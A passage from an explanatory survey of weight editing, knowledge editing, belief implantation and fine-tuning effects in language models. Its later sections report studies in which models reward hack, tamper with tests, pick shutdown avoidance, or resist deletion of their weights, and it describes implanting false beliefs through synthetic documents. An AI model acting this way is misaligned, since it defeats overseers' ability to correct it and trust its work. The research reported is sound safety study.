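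Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then used the pairs to make a steering vector in the usual way. This vector, u, is the looping direction and has length 1.

Astra then changed the weights instead of adding the vector at run time. A layer's table of weights W consists of columns. The layer multiplies each column wⱼ by one incoming activation hⱼ and adds up the results. Some columns point partly along u, so they push the model towards looping whenever their activation is high. The edit was

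wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

With α = 1, the column has no component along u. With α = 6, a column that used to add 1 unit of u now subtracts 5, which pushes the model away from looping. Astra applied this to 64 columns in each of two layers.

Accuracy on practice problems was about 9% before any edit. Removing u from every column in the two layers raised it to 33%, and the final edit raised it to 55%. The same kind of edit with a random direction raised it to only 12.5%.

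At each token, the edit adds some amount of u to the layer's output, depending on the incoming activations. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that this is a special case of steering, with a fixed direction and a strength that varies with context. They improved on the edit by training the part that sets the strength. They found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real answers.

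The Qwen edit seems to be weaker evidence than Takehi and colleagues suggest that language models can work directly on the weights of other networks. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra used Python programs and up to 50 batches of practice problems, much as a human engineer might. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the whole attempt took 20.3 hours, including a service outage. Astra spent about 8 of those hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry replaced that search with a standard optimisation method that searches for a change with a strong effect on looping text and almost none on productive text. Barry's edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test, and changed an eighth as many weights.

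*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit's gain with that of less compute-intensive ways to stop loops, such as different sampling settings. They also ran Astra only once for each number of practice batches, and the results were uneven. With 25 batches instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%.

Even so, the edit clearly worked, perhaps because looping is a tendency that appears across many tasks and always needs the same correction, which is to stop repeating and go on. A single direction can therefore help with both algebra and following instructions, whereas a wrong diagnosis on Liu's medical questions needs a different correction for every patient. The looping direction also seems largely separate from the model's mathematical ability, since removing it from the two layers improved accuracy, while removing the overthinking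 direction reduced it.

The model also had to be able to solve the problems once it stopped looping. When Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that rarely loops, Gemma's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Most of what the edit repaired in Qwen was a failure of tendency, though it had looked like poor mathematics.

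## Repairing stored facts by editing weights

The weight change that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from repeating itself acted on a tendency that appears in many tasks, whereas a knowledge edit targets a single fact. An edit usually gets a model to repeat the new fact, but is much less successful at changing the answers that depend on it. If edits worked perfectly, an airline could correct an outdated refund window in the model once, instead of supplying the correct one in every conversation.

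### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". They added noise to the subject's name, which made the model lose the answer. They then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

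Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Its last step multiplies a list of activations k by a table of weights W. Meng and colleagues treat this table as a store. The list k is a key that identifies the subject, and Wk is the value that the store returns for it, a list of numbers containing what the model has learned about the Space Needle. An edit should make one key, k\*, return a new value, v\*, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), does this with

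Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where Ŵ is the edited table and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that Ŵk\* equals v\* exactly. C describes which combinations of numbers are common in ordinary keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, keeps the change away from those combinations. The change has rank one because every row of the added table is a multiple of the same list, C⁻¹k\*.

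Suppose a key has two numbers and a value has one. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), its value is 2, and the new value should be 12. In ordinary keys the first number is usually larger than the second, so suppose C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1), Λ is 9, and the edit adds (1, 9) to the weights. The Space Needle's value rises by 10, to 12, while the value for the key (1, 0) rises by only 1. Adding (5, 5) would also raise the Space Needle's value by 10, but it would raise the value for (1, 0) by 5.

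To get k\*, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name, and averages the activations at the last token. It then searches for a v\* that makes the model continue the sentence with "Paris". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The formula then gives the new weights in one step. On a standard test, ROME got GPT-2 XL to give the new answer for 99.8% of facts.

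Later methods also treat a layer as a store of keys and values. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that the keys of other facts don't use, so the values for those facts should stay the same. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) still uses both methods as baselines.

This kind of edit works in only one direction. A question about the landmarks of Paris uses a key for Paris, and the edit barely changes that key's value, so the reversed statement needs a second edit.

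### Right answers with wrong endings

The 99.8% figure overstates what a user would see. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that small open models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and tested the models as ordinary question-answering systems. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% success, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Two of the six, which store edits in added modules, lowered the average by scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

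Testers usually give the edited model part of the answer. To check for "Horacio Coppola", a tester supplies "Horacio", whatever the model wrote, and checks its prediction for the next token. The tester also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama-3-8B continue until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. One answer correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name. Another gave the right date for April Fools' Day but falsely added that it ends at noon on April 2nd.

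Long series of edits do much more damage. After 1,000 sequential edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly and lost nearly all their correct answers to unrelated questions. A constrained form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5% on the edited questions. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits in one batch, but still scored below 30%. The study did not include AlphaEdit, which might have limited the damage.

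### What should follow from an edited fact

A changed fact usually implies other changes. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced six tests of whether an edit also makes those changes. In the paper's main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows ROME's average scores on four of the tests with GPT-2 XL.

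| What the model should get right after the edit | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| The edit combined with facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
| Questions that reach Prince through another fact | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about Prince, which should not change | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

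The results cover only edits that worked and questions whose underlying facts the model had given correctly beforehand. The last row therefore measures damage, because the model mostly could no longer name these facts after the edit. Edits did carry over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting.

Averaged over all six tests, the editing methods scored between 38 and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. A prompt beginning "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, beat ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. Edits to facts about well-known subjects had the least effect on the facts' logical consequences. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME got 53.8% of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones, possibly because more facts depend on a popular subject. In 73 to 80%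 of the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model gave a different wrong answer or wrote that the answer was unknown, rather than giving its old answer.

Questions that need several facts in sequence are harder still. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) edited a model's facts so that James Watt was the creator of the film *WALL-E* and the University of Glasgow had its headquarters in Beijing. They then asked in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. To answer, the model has to go from the film to Watt, then to his employer, the University of Glasgow, and then to Beijing. The table shows results for GPT-J, with its accuracy on the original answers in the first row.

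| GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions | The same, with reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

These scores are generous, because a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of three wordings.

The gap may arise because the question never mentions the University of Glasgow. The model has to work out the name internally, and by then it may already have passed the edited layer. ROME's score rises when the model writes out its reasoning, which puts the name into the text, where the edited layer can process it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing the same fact into a model more than once, at different layers, adds at least 15.5 points on two-step questions but also disturbs more unrelated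 facts.

Recent evaluations still find a gap between recalling an edited fact and reasoning from it. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), ROME and fine-tuning did poorly on facts entailed by an edit, while a method that changes individual neurons did better. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found high recall but much weaker multi-step reasoning, both for weight edits and for facts supplied in the prompt. Both benchmarks mainly use old models, but *TASK Memory* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for edits to the newer Qwen3-8B. The model answered 5.5% of the *MQuAKE* questions correctly after edits, compared with 2.8% without edits and 69.0% with the new facts in its prompt.

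An edited refund agent could therefore answer "24 hours" when asked about the refund window and still refund a ticket bought three days ago, because refusing that refund is only a consequence of the edited fact. ROME also needs each edit to have a subject, a relation and one new value, so a refund rule with an exception for insured tickets doesn't fit.

### How deeply a model accepts an implanted fact

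An alternative is to train the model on many documents written as if the new fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The prompting method used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts that Claude wrote for each fact. AlphaEdit was given a detailed account of the fact, split into single-sentence claims. The training used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, such as news articles and textbook passages written by a language model, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

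They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- Generality: whether the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone disputes it.
- Internal representation: whether a truth probe classifies the implanted fact as true.

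Prompting the model and training it on documents both got it to use most of the facts in related tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. In one test of whether the model would keep a fact when challenged, a system prompt told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave the fact up. Only the document-trained model usually kept it, and it tended to argue back. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken such beliefs in Qwen3-32B.

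Even training on the documents did not fully implant facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Training worked much better for plausible facts. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events.

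The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because the method is designed for single sentences and each implanted fact was a story of several paragraphs. It also scored models higher for defending falsehoods. A prompted model that abandons a false cake temperature under pressure is arguably behaving well, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would abandon a true correction as easily. A new refund window should be among the easier facts to implant, because it doesn't contradict basic knowledge.

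*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports the same weakness with implausible facts. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) raises a more serious challenge, arguing that a model can pass these behavioural tests without having absorbed the belief. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task) as an acceptable way to help developers find those flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even in debate.

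Next, they rewarded the model for hacking coding tests. Models trained this way often start to behave badly in other areas too, and telling them in the prompt during training that the hacking is acceptable prevents this. If the documents had really changed the model's belief, they should have prevented it too. Instead, the model became more misaligned than one that had learned to hack without the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did make the model adopt those views once it had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. This result may not extend to ordinary facts, because whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a question of values, but it is a good reason to retest an implanted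 belief after any further training.

Training on synthetic documents also requires a new run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one copy of Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new facts, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of responses, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 facts. The trained model abandoned the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on a single fact did, but it kept most of its ability to tell real entities from invented ones, which single-fact training damaged.

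Much of this gain would be of little use to an airline, which wants its refund agent to cite the policy. The original model scored so low largely because, when it went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from.

### Text for the fact, an edit's key for the address

An agent can have a correct note in its prompt and still answer wrongly. Zhao and colleagues measured three errors of this kind in open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

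- Ignoring the note: the model gave the outdated fact from its weights. This happened on 4.9 to 46.3% of questions where the weights held such a fact.
- Misapplying the note: the model gave the note's answer to the same kind of question about a different subject. This happened on 5.3 to 24.3% of questions that the model could answer without the note, and on up to 49% when the researchers also edited the fact into the weights.
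- Confusing versions: when both an old and a revised note were in memory, 53% of Qwen3-8B's answers about revised facts gave the old value.

The stronger closed models discussed earlier almost always followed the text they were given, so they may ignore notes less often. Making a model rely more on its notes would not help with the second error and could make it worse.

TASK Memory gives each tool a different job. A text note contains the fact. The key that an editor would use to change that fact serves as an address, which the system uses to decide whether a question is about the note. Two steering vectors then control whether the model uses the note. For each question, the system calculates

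r = max û·k

over the question's tokens, where k is the activation list at a token and û is C⁻¹k\* from the ROME formula, scaled so that the note's own key gives r = 1. If r reaches a threshold set for that note, the system adds a vector v⁺, which pushes the model to adopt the note. Otherwise it adds v⁻, which pushes the model to answer as if the note weren't there. The system can also load the weight edit itself when the address matches, and remove it afterwards.

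The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 300 invented changes to facts. The prompt included the note for every question, relevant or not, except in the rows without text.

| Set-up | Reworded questions about the fact answered with the new value | Questions about other subjects wrongly answered with it |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Text | 88.2% | 39.2% |
| Text and one general vector, always on | 88.2% | 43.5% |
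| Weight edit alone | 79.7% | 2.8% |
| Text and weight edit | 96.8% | 52.7% |
| Steering vectors alone | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Text and steering vectors | 96.7% | 7.5% |
| Text, weight edit and steering vectors | 97.3% | 16.3% |

Without the text, the steering vectors did no better than no memory, even though each v⁺ was trained to make the correct answer more likely and so could in principle have contained it. The vectors changed the model's tendency to use or disregard the note. That tendency is mostly the same for every fact, since the average of all 300 pairs of vectors worked almost as well as each note's own pair. But the address was needed to tell the vectors apart in use, and the general vector, which had no address, slightly increased the number of misapplied notes.

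The weight edit alone did fairly well on direct questions and rarely affected other subjects. But when it was combined with the text, the model misapplied notes more often than with either one alone, so giving a model the same fact in two forms can do harm. The edit was useful mainly for multi-step questions, where adding it to the text raised accuracy from 69.0% to 76.8%. Adding v⁺ as well made no further difference, and using both vectors with the text but without the edit lowered accuracy to 62.2%. A multi-step question doesn't name the intermediate subject, so the system wrongly judged needed notes irrelevant and added v⁻.

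For single facts, the most valuable part of the edit was its key. When an agent searched 300 notes by keyword, irrelevant notes often reached the prompt, and Qwen3-8B kept only 64.9% of its correct answers to questions about other subjects. Using the key to check each note before adding it to the prompt raised this to 96.9%, without steering or weight changes.

Steering could not resolve a conflict between two versions of a note. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of answers that gave the old value from 13.3% to 48.0%, because the vectors for both versions were active and each pushed the model toward a different answer. Once the system retired the old note and its vectors, the share fell to zero. On Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 54.7% to 10.0%. It stayed above zero partly because the model, which has to judge whether a new note replaces an old one, missed 14% of the updates. For the agent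 with last year's refund policy, finding and removing the old document should therefore come before trying to change how the agent reads it.

The address also depends on the question naming its subject. A customer who writes "can I get my money back?" mentions neither the fare type nor the refund policy. On 128 questions about past conversations, checking notes by address reduced correct answers from 96 to 39. An address based on the meaning of the whole question worked better, but the gains were small. Using this address and the steering vectors, Qwen3-8B answered 34.2% of the questions in another conversation test, compared with 30.8% with keyword search alone and 60.3% with the entire conversation in the prompt.

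## Fine-tuning for facts and for tendencies

Training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents can implant a single fact, but most fine-tuning uses much smaller sets of example questions and answers. Developers usually want these examples to teach a way of responding, such as following instructions. The answers also contain facts, some new to the model, so this training can change both what the model knows and how readily it answers.

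### New facts at the expense of old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the side effects of fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, on new facts. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt, taking one greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared, highly known if every greedy answer was right, and maybe known if only some greedy answers were right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of facts and tested it on other questions.

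The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them had done little harm. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all, but it got many questions wrong that it used to answer reliably.

| Facts used in training | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known test questions, after 50 passes |
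|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Facts that the model half knew made the best training examples, probably because they taught it to recall facts it had stored but couldn't reliably produce. Over all the mixtures, a straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown facts, learning all of them lowers the score by about four points.

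Gekhman and colleagues treated the lost answers as hallucinations, meaning false statements that sound plausible. One explanation was that training on unfamiliar answers gives the model a habit of stating things it doesn't know. Another was that the new facts damage the old ones. Both produce wrong answers, so measuring accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested these explanations by teaching small Qwen models which countries invented places were in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the identifiers by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, names that were part city and part identifier did an intermediate amount of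 harm. If the cause were a general habit of answering, city-like names and identifiers should have done similar harm.

This points mainly to interference. The previous section described a layer as a store of keys and values. In the same picture, a training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old one by roughly

(push towards the new answer) × (k_new · k_old)

where k_new and k_old are the keys of the two subjects. The keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece. The key for a random identifier has much less in common with Milan's. Ordinary training lacks ROME's correction for common keys.

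The experiment doesn't rule out a change in tendency, though. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts the model had known well, so their results wouldn't show whether it had become more likely to guess about facts it had never known.

They also found two ways to limit the damage. In their main experiment, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Training only the attention layers mostly prevented this drop, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts, so this method is useful for teaching a format or a manner. For teaching facts, they used self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model early in training and penalises later versions whose predictions drift from the copy's. This reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as with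 ordinary fine-tuning.

### Steering during training

Anthropic's persona vectors include one for hallucination. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, researchers in the company's fellows programme used it while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after December 2023. They suspected that new facts and inventions look alike in training, since both are statements the model would not have made before, so learning the facts might make it more likely to make things up.

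Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted tendency during training and removes it afterwards. The vector already inclines the model to state unfamiliar things, so the weights need to change less to produce that inclination. This method was compared with ordinary training followed by steering against hallucination at run time.

| Method | New facts answered correctly | Hallucination score, from 0 to 100 |
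|---|---|---|
| No training | 6% | about 20 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | higher |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then steering at run time | 37% | about 20 |
| Steering during fine-tuning | 79% | about 20 |

Steering at run time lowered the score by 56 points, apparently because the vector suppressed true statements the model had just learned along with invented ones. It also damaged general knowledge. Steering during training largely avoided that damage, but the model did not learn roughly 140 of the 1,000 facts that ordinary training would have taught it. An airline using this method would have to check that the model had learned its refund window.

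The hallucination score is based on one small model answering only 20 questions, ten times each. It also measures a different side effect from the one Kaplan and colleagues studied, so comparing the 14-point worsening here with the much smaller one from self-distillation doesn't show which method is better. An engineer who adds facts by fine-tuning should test the model for lost knowledge and new fabrications.

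The same technique can reduce a tendency the model had before training. When the researchers applied it while training on accurate medical answers, hallucination and flattery fell from their original levels to near zero, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

### Working out the best button and pressing another

In agents, a tendency can also produce the knowing-doing gap seen in the stock-ordering test. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payouts. The player has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that might be better.

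A standard strategy called UCB (upper confidence bound), in its usual form, scores each button by adding its average payout to a bonus that shrinks each time the player presses it. Untried buttons score highest. Schmied and colleagues had Gemma2 27B, an open Google model, write out this method, calculate the scores and then choose a button.

The model's reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when its reasoning was correct, the model usually made the greedy choice, which was to press the best-scoring button it had already tried. The paper gives the share of greedy choices as 58% in one place and 64% in another, and the share of optimal choices as 21%.

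The optimal and greedy choices differ only when the best-scoring button is one the model has never pressed. The gap therefore comes specifically from a tendency to stay with familiar buttons. It may also look larger than it is, because failing to try a single button can count as an error in every remaining round.

Schmied and colleagues tried to change this inclination with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. They trained the smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, on the models' own written reasoning and the rewards that followed. Both models then lost less reward to poor choices. The share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. This model also tended to choose whichever button appeared most often in its context. Training cut the share of such choices from 70% to 35% when there were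 few repetitions, but the tendency remained strong when there were many.

The payouts rewarded exploration only indirectly. Adding a point each time the model tried a new button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. Training on examples from a UCB player also worked, and brought the 2B model close to UCB's results.

The largest gain came from making the agent press every button once at the start. Gemma2 27B then almost matched the UCB algorithm without any training, so much of its poor play came from lacking facts it had never collected. Similarly, some agents in teams lacked documents because they had not asked for them. Pressing every button gives the agent the facts for one game, while training can change whether it looks for them in the next.

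Schmied and colleagues measured the gap between reasoning and action in the 27B model but trained only the two smaller models, so their evidence that training narrows the gap is indirect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*PaperGuide*, 2026) trained small agents to write a plan for searching scientific papers and then follow it, with separate rewards for the plan and the answer. Their agents improved by 3 to 5% on a score that combines accuracy with the number of steps. The researchers attribute wasted steps in such searches to the same gap, though better planning could also explain the gain.

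### A missing fact and a readiness to guess

Some failures combine a missing fact with a tendency. When asked for the birthday of the researcher Adam Kalai and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It apparently lacked the date, but it could still have answered that it didn't know.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models will inevitably lack some facts, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They attribute the guessing that remains after later training to the way developers score answers.

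Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

score for answering = p − c(1 − p)

which is greater than zero only when p > c/(1 + c). At 20% confidence, a guess is worth 0.2 points if errors cost nothing, so it beats abstaining. If an error costs one point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining wins.

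| Points lost for an error | Expected score of a guess at 20% confidence | Confidence needed before answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | above 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | above 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | above 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | above 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that established tests should deduct points for errors and that each question should state how confident a model must be to answer, so that the model can adjust. Adding separate tests for hallucination would not be enough while the main ones still favour guesses.

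The arithmetic shows which response scores best, but not whether a model can estimate its own chance of being right. A penalty can discourage guesses the model is unsure of, but it can't reveal a false belief the model is confident in. If the refund agent is 95% confident in last year's policy, it should still answer under every penalty in the table.

Ordinary fine-tuning examples can also teach a model to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes earlier research which found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar facts in their training examples. If those responses are all confident, the model learns to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the answer.

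Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed this lesson from the training data. Before fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, they split each example answer into separate claims and asked the model five questions about each one. If the model couldn't consistently recall a claim, they rewrote the answer without it, or replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained. They kept about 79% of the factual claims. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, and asked both for biographies of 500 people.

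| Biographies | Original training answers | Rewritten training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Correct claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims that were correct | 36.0% | 56.2% |

By these figures, false claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while correct ones fell by half. Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the other copy had invented details. This repairs the tendency to guess, but the model has no more information about those people than before. Someone who needs the biography still has to supply the facts, and a user who would have checked each claim may prefer the longer, less reliable version.

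### Learning a behaviour from descriptions of it

A model can also learn a behaviour that training only describes, without showing or rewarding it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

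Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found a similar effect with a harmful behaviour. One set of documents described a fictional world in which Anthropic's Claude often reward hacks, and another described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. Some smaller models did not follow this pattern. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as tampering with tests, but some weaker effects remained. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary.

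Later studies suggest that the effect extends beyond one behaviour and one company's models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, adding synthetic documents about AI conduct as roughly 1% of the text. They asked the models what an AI assistant would do in situations where a harmful choice, such as avoiding shutdown, would be useful to it. The model trained without these documents picked the harmful option 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%.

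The good examples also helped on topics the documents did not cover, but the bad ones made no difference there. After further training, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one without added documents. Descriptions of behaviour can therefore have lasting effects, but models don't simply adopt the behaviour described.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models to answer questions about what "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights, another that it was the running process, and others that they were a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The training text described no conduct, and Hao and Ho filtered out any statement of a wish, intention or value. After training, each version was more likely to reject a proposal to end the thing it had learned to identify with. The weights version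 rejected a plan to delete its weights 45 percentage points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell.

### Whether a tendency is a belief

These results support the strongest objection to separating tendencies from information. The documents gave the models information, much of it false, and changed what the models tended to do. A tendency might therefore be a belief about what kind of character is speaking. If so, the agent that pays a pleading customer has a false or unwanted belief about the assistant whose words it is writing, and its failure is a failure of information.

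Marks and colleagues give the most developed version of this view. They compare a language model to an author who can write many characters, with the AI assistant as one of them. Each training example is evidence about that character. The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (how likely one character is to respond this way / how likely the other is)

Training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in other areas, and adding a request for such code to the training prompts prevents this. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is careful rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely as a careful one to write insecure code without being asked. One example of such code changes the odds to 99 to 50, and a second changes them to 99 to 2,500. If the user asks for insecure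 code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1.

The view also explains another result from Hao and Ho. The version that identified with its weights resisted deletion, but it approved a shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would continue elsewhere, and only 18% of the time when the replacement was an unrelated model. Such a large difference would follow from a belief about what the model is, but not from a general tendency to resist shutdown.

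The distinction concerns what repairs a failure, whatever form the cause takes inside the model. If a model makes errors because it lacks a refund window, supplying the window stops them. But beliefs learned from descriptions can persist after a correction. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents describing AI users as either mostly helpful to others or mostly exploitative. The copies still differed in what they stated about users when a system message said that the training had included false information.

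The two copies also acted differently when their predictions were nearly the same. In a game where the model sends money to a partner who may return some, both learned that an AI user had been generous in ten earlier exchanges. They predicted almost the same return if they sent everything, $14.9 and $15.2, but the copy trained on exploitative users sent $3.7 and the other sent $8.6. Correcting their predictions would not have closed that gap. A defender of the character view could answer that the copies differed in a belief about themselves, and the experiment can't exclude this.

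Beliefs about one's own character are also unusual because their truth depends on one's behaviour. "This assistant never gives way to pleading" is true only if the assistant doesn't give way, so an engineer has no independent fact to supply and can make the statement true only by changing the behaviour. By contrast, an engineer can look up the refund window, which is 24 hours whatever the agent writes.

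Some tendencies also don't look like beliefs about a character. Gemma2 2B copied the most frequent button even when it gave poor rewards, and a small Qwen model repeated the same lines until it ran out of space. Marks and colleagues explain comparable oddities as a limited author writing the character badly. That may be right, but if every habit that suits a character counts as a belief and every other habit as a limitation, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the view. They are unsure how complete the view is, and in a summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model* they add that longer and more intensive training may make future models less like characters.

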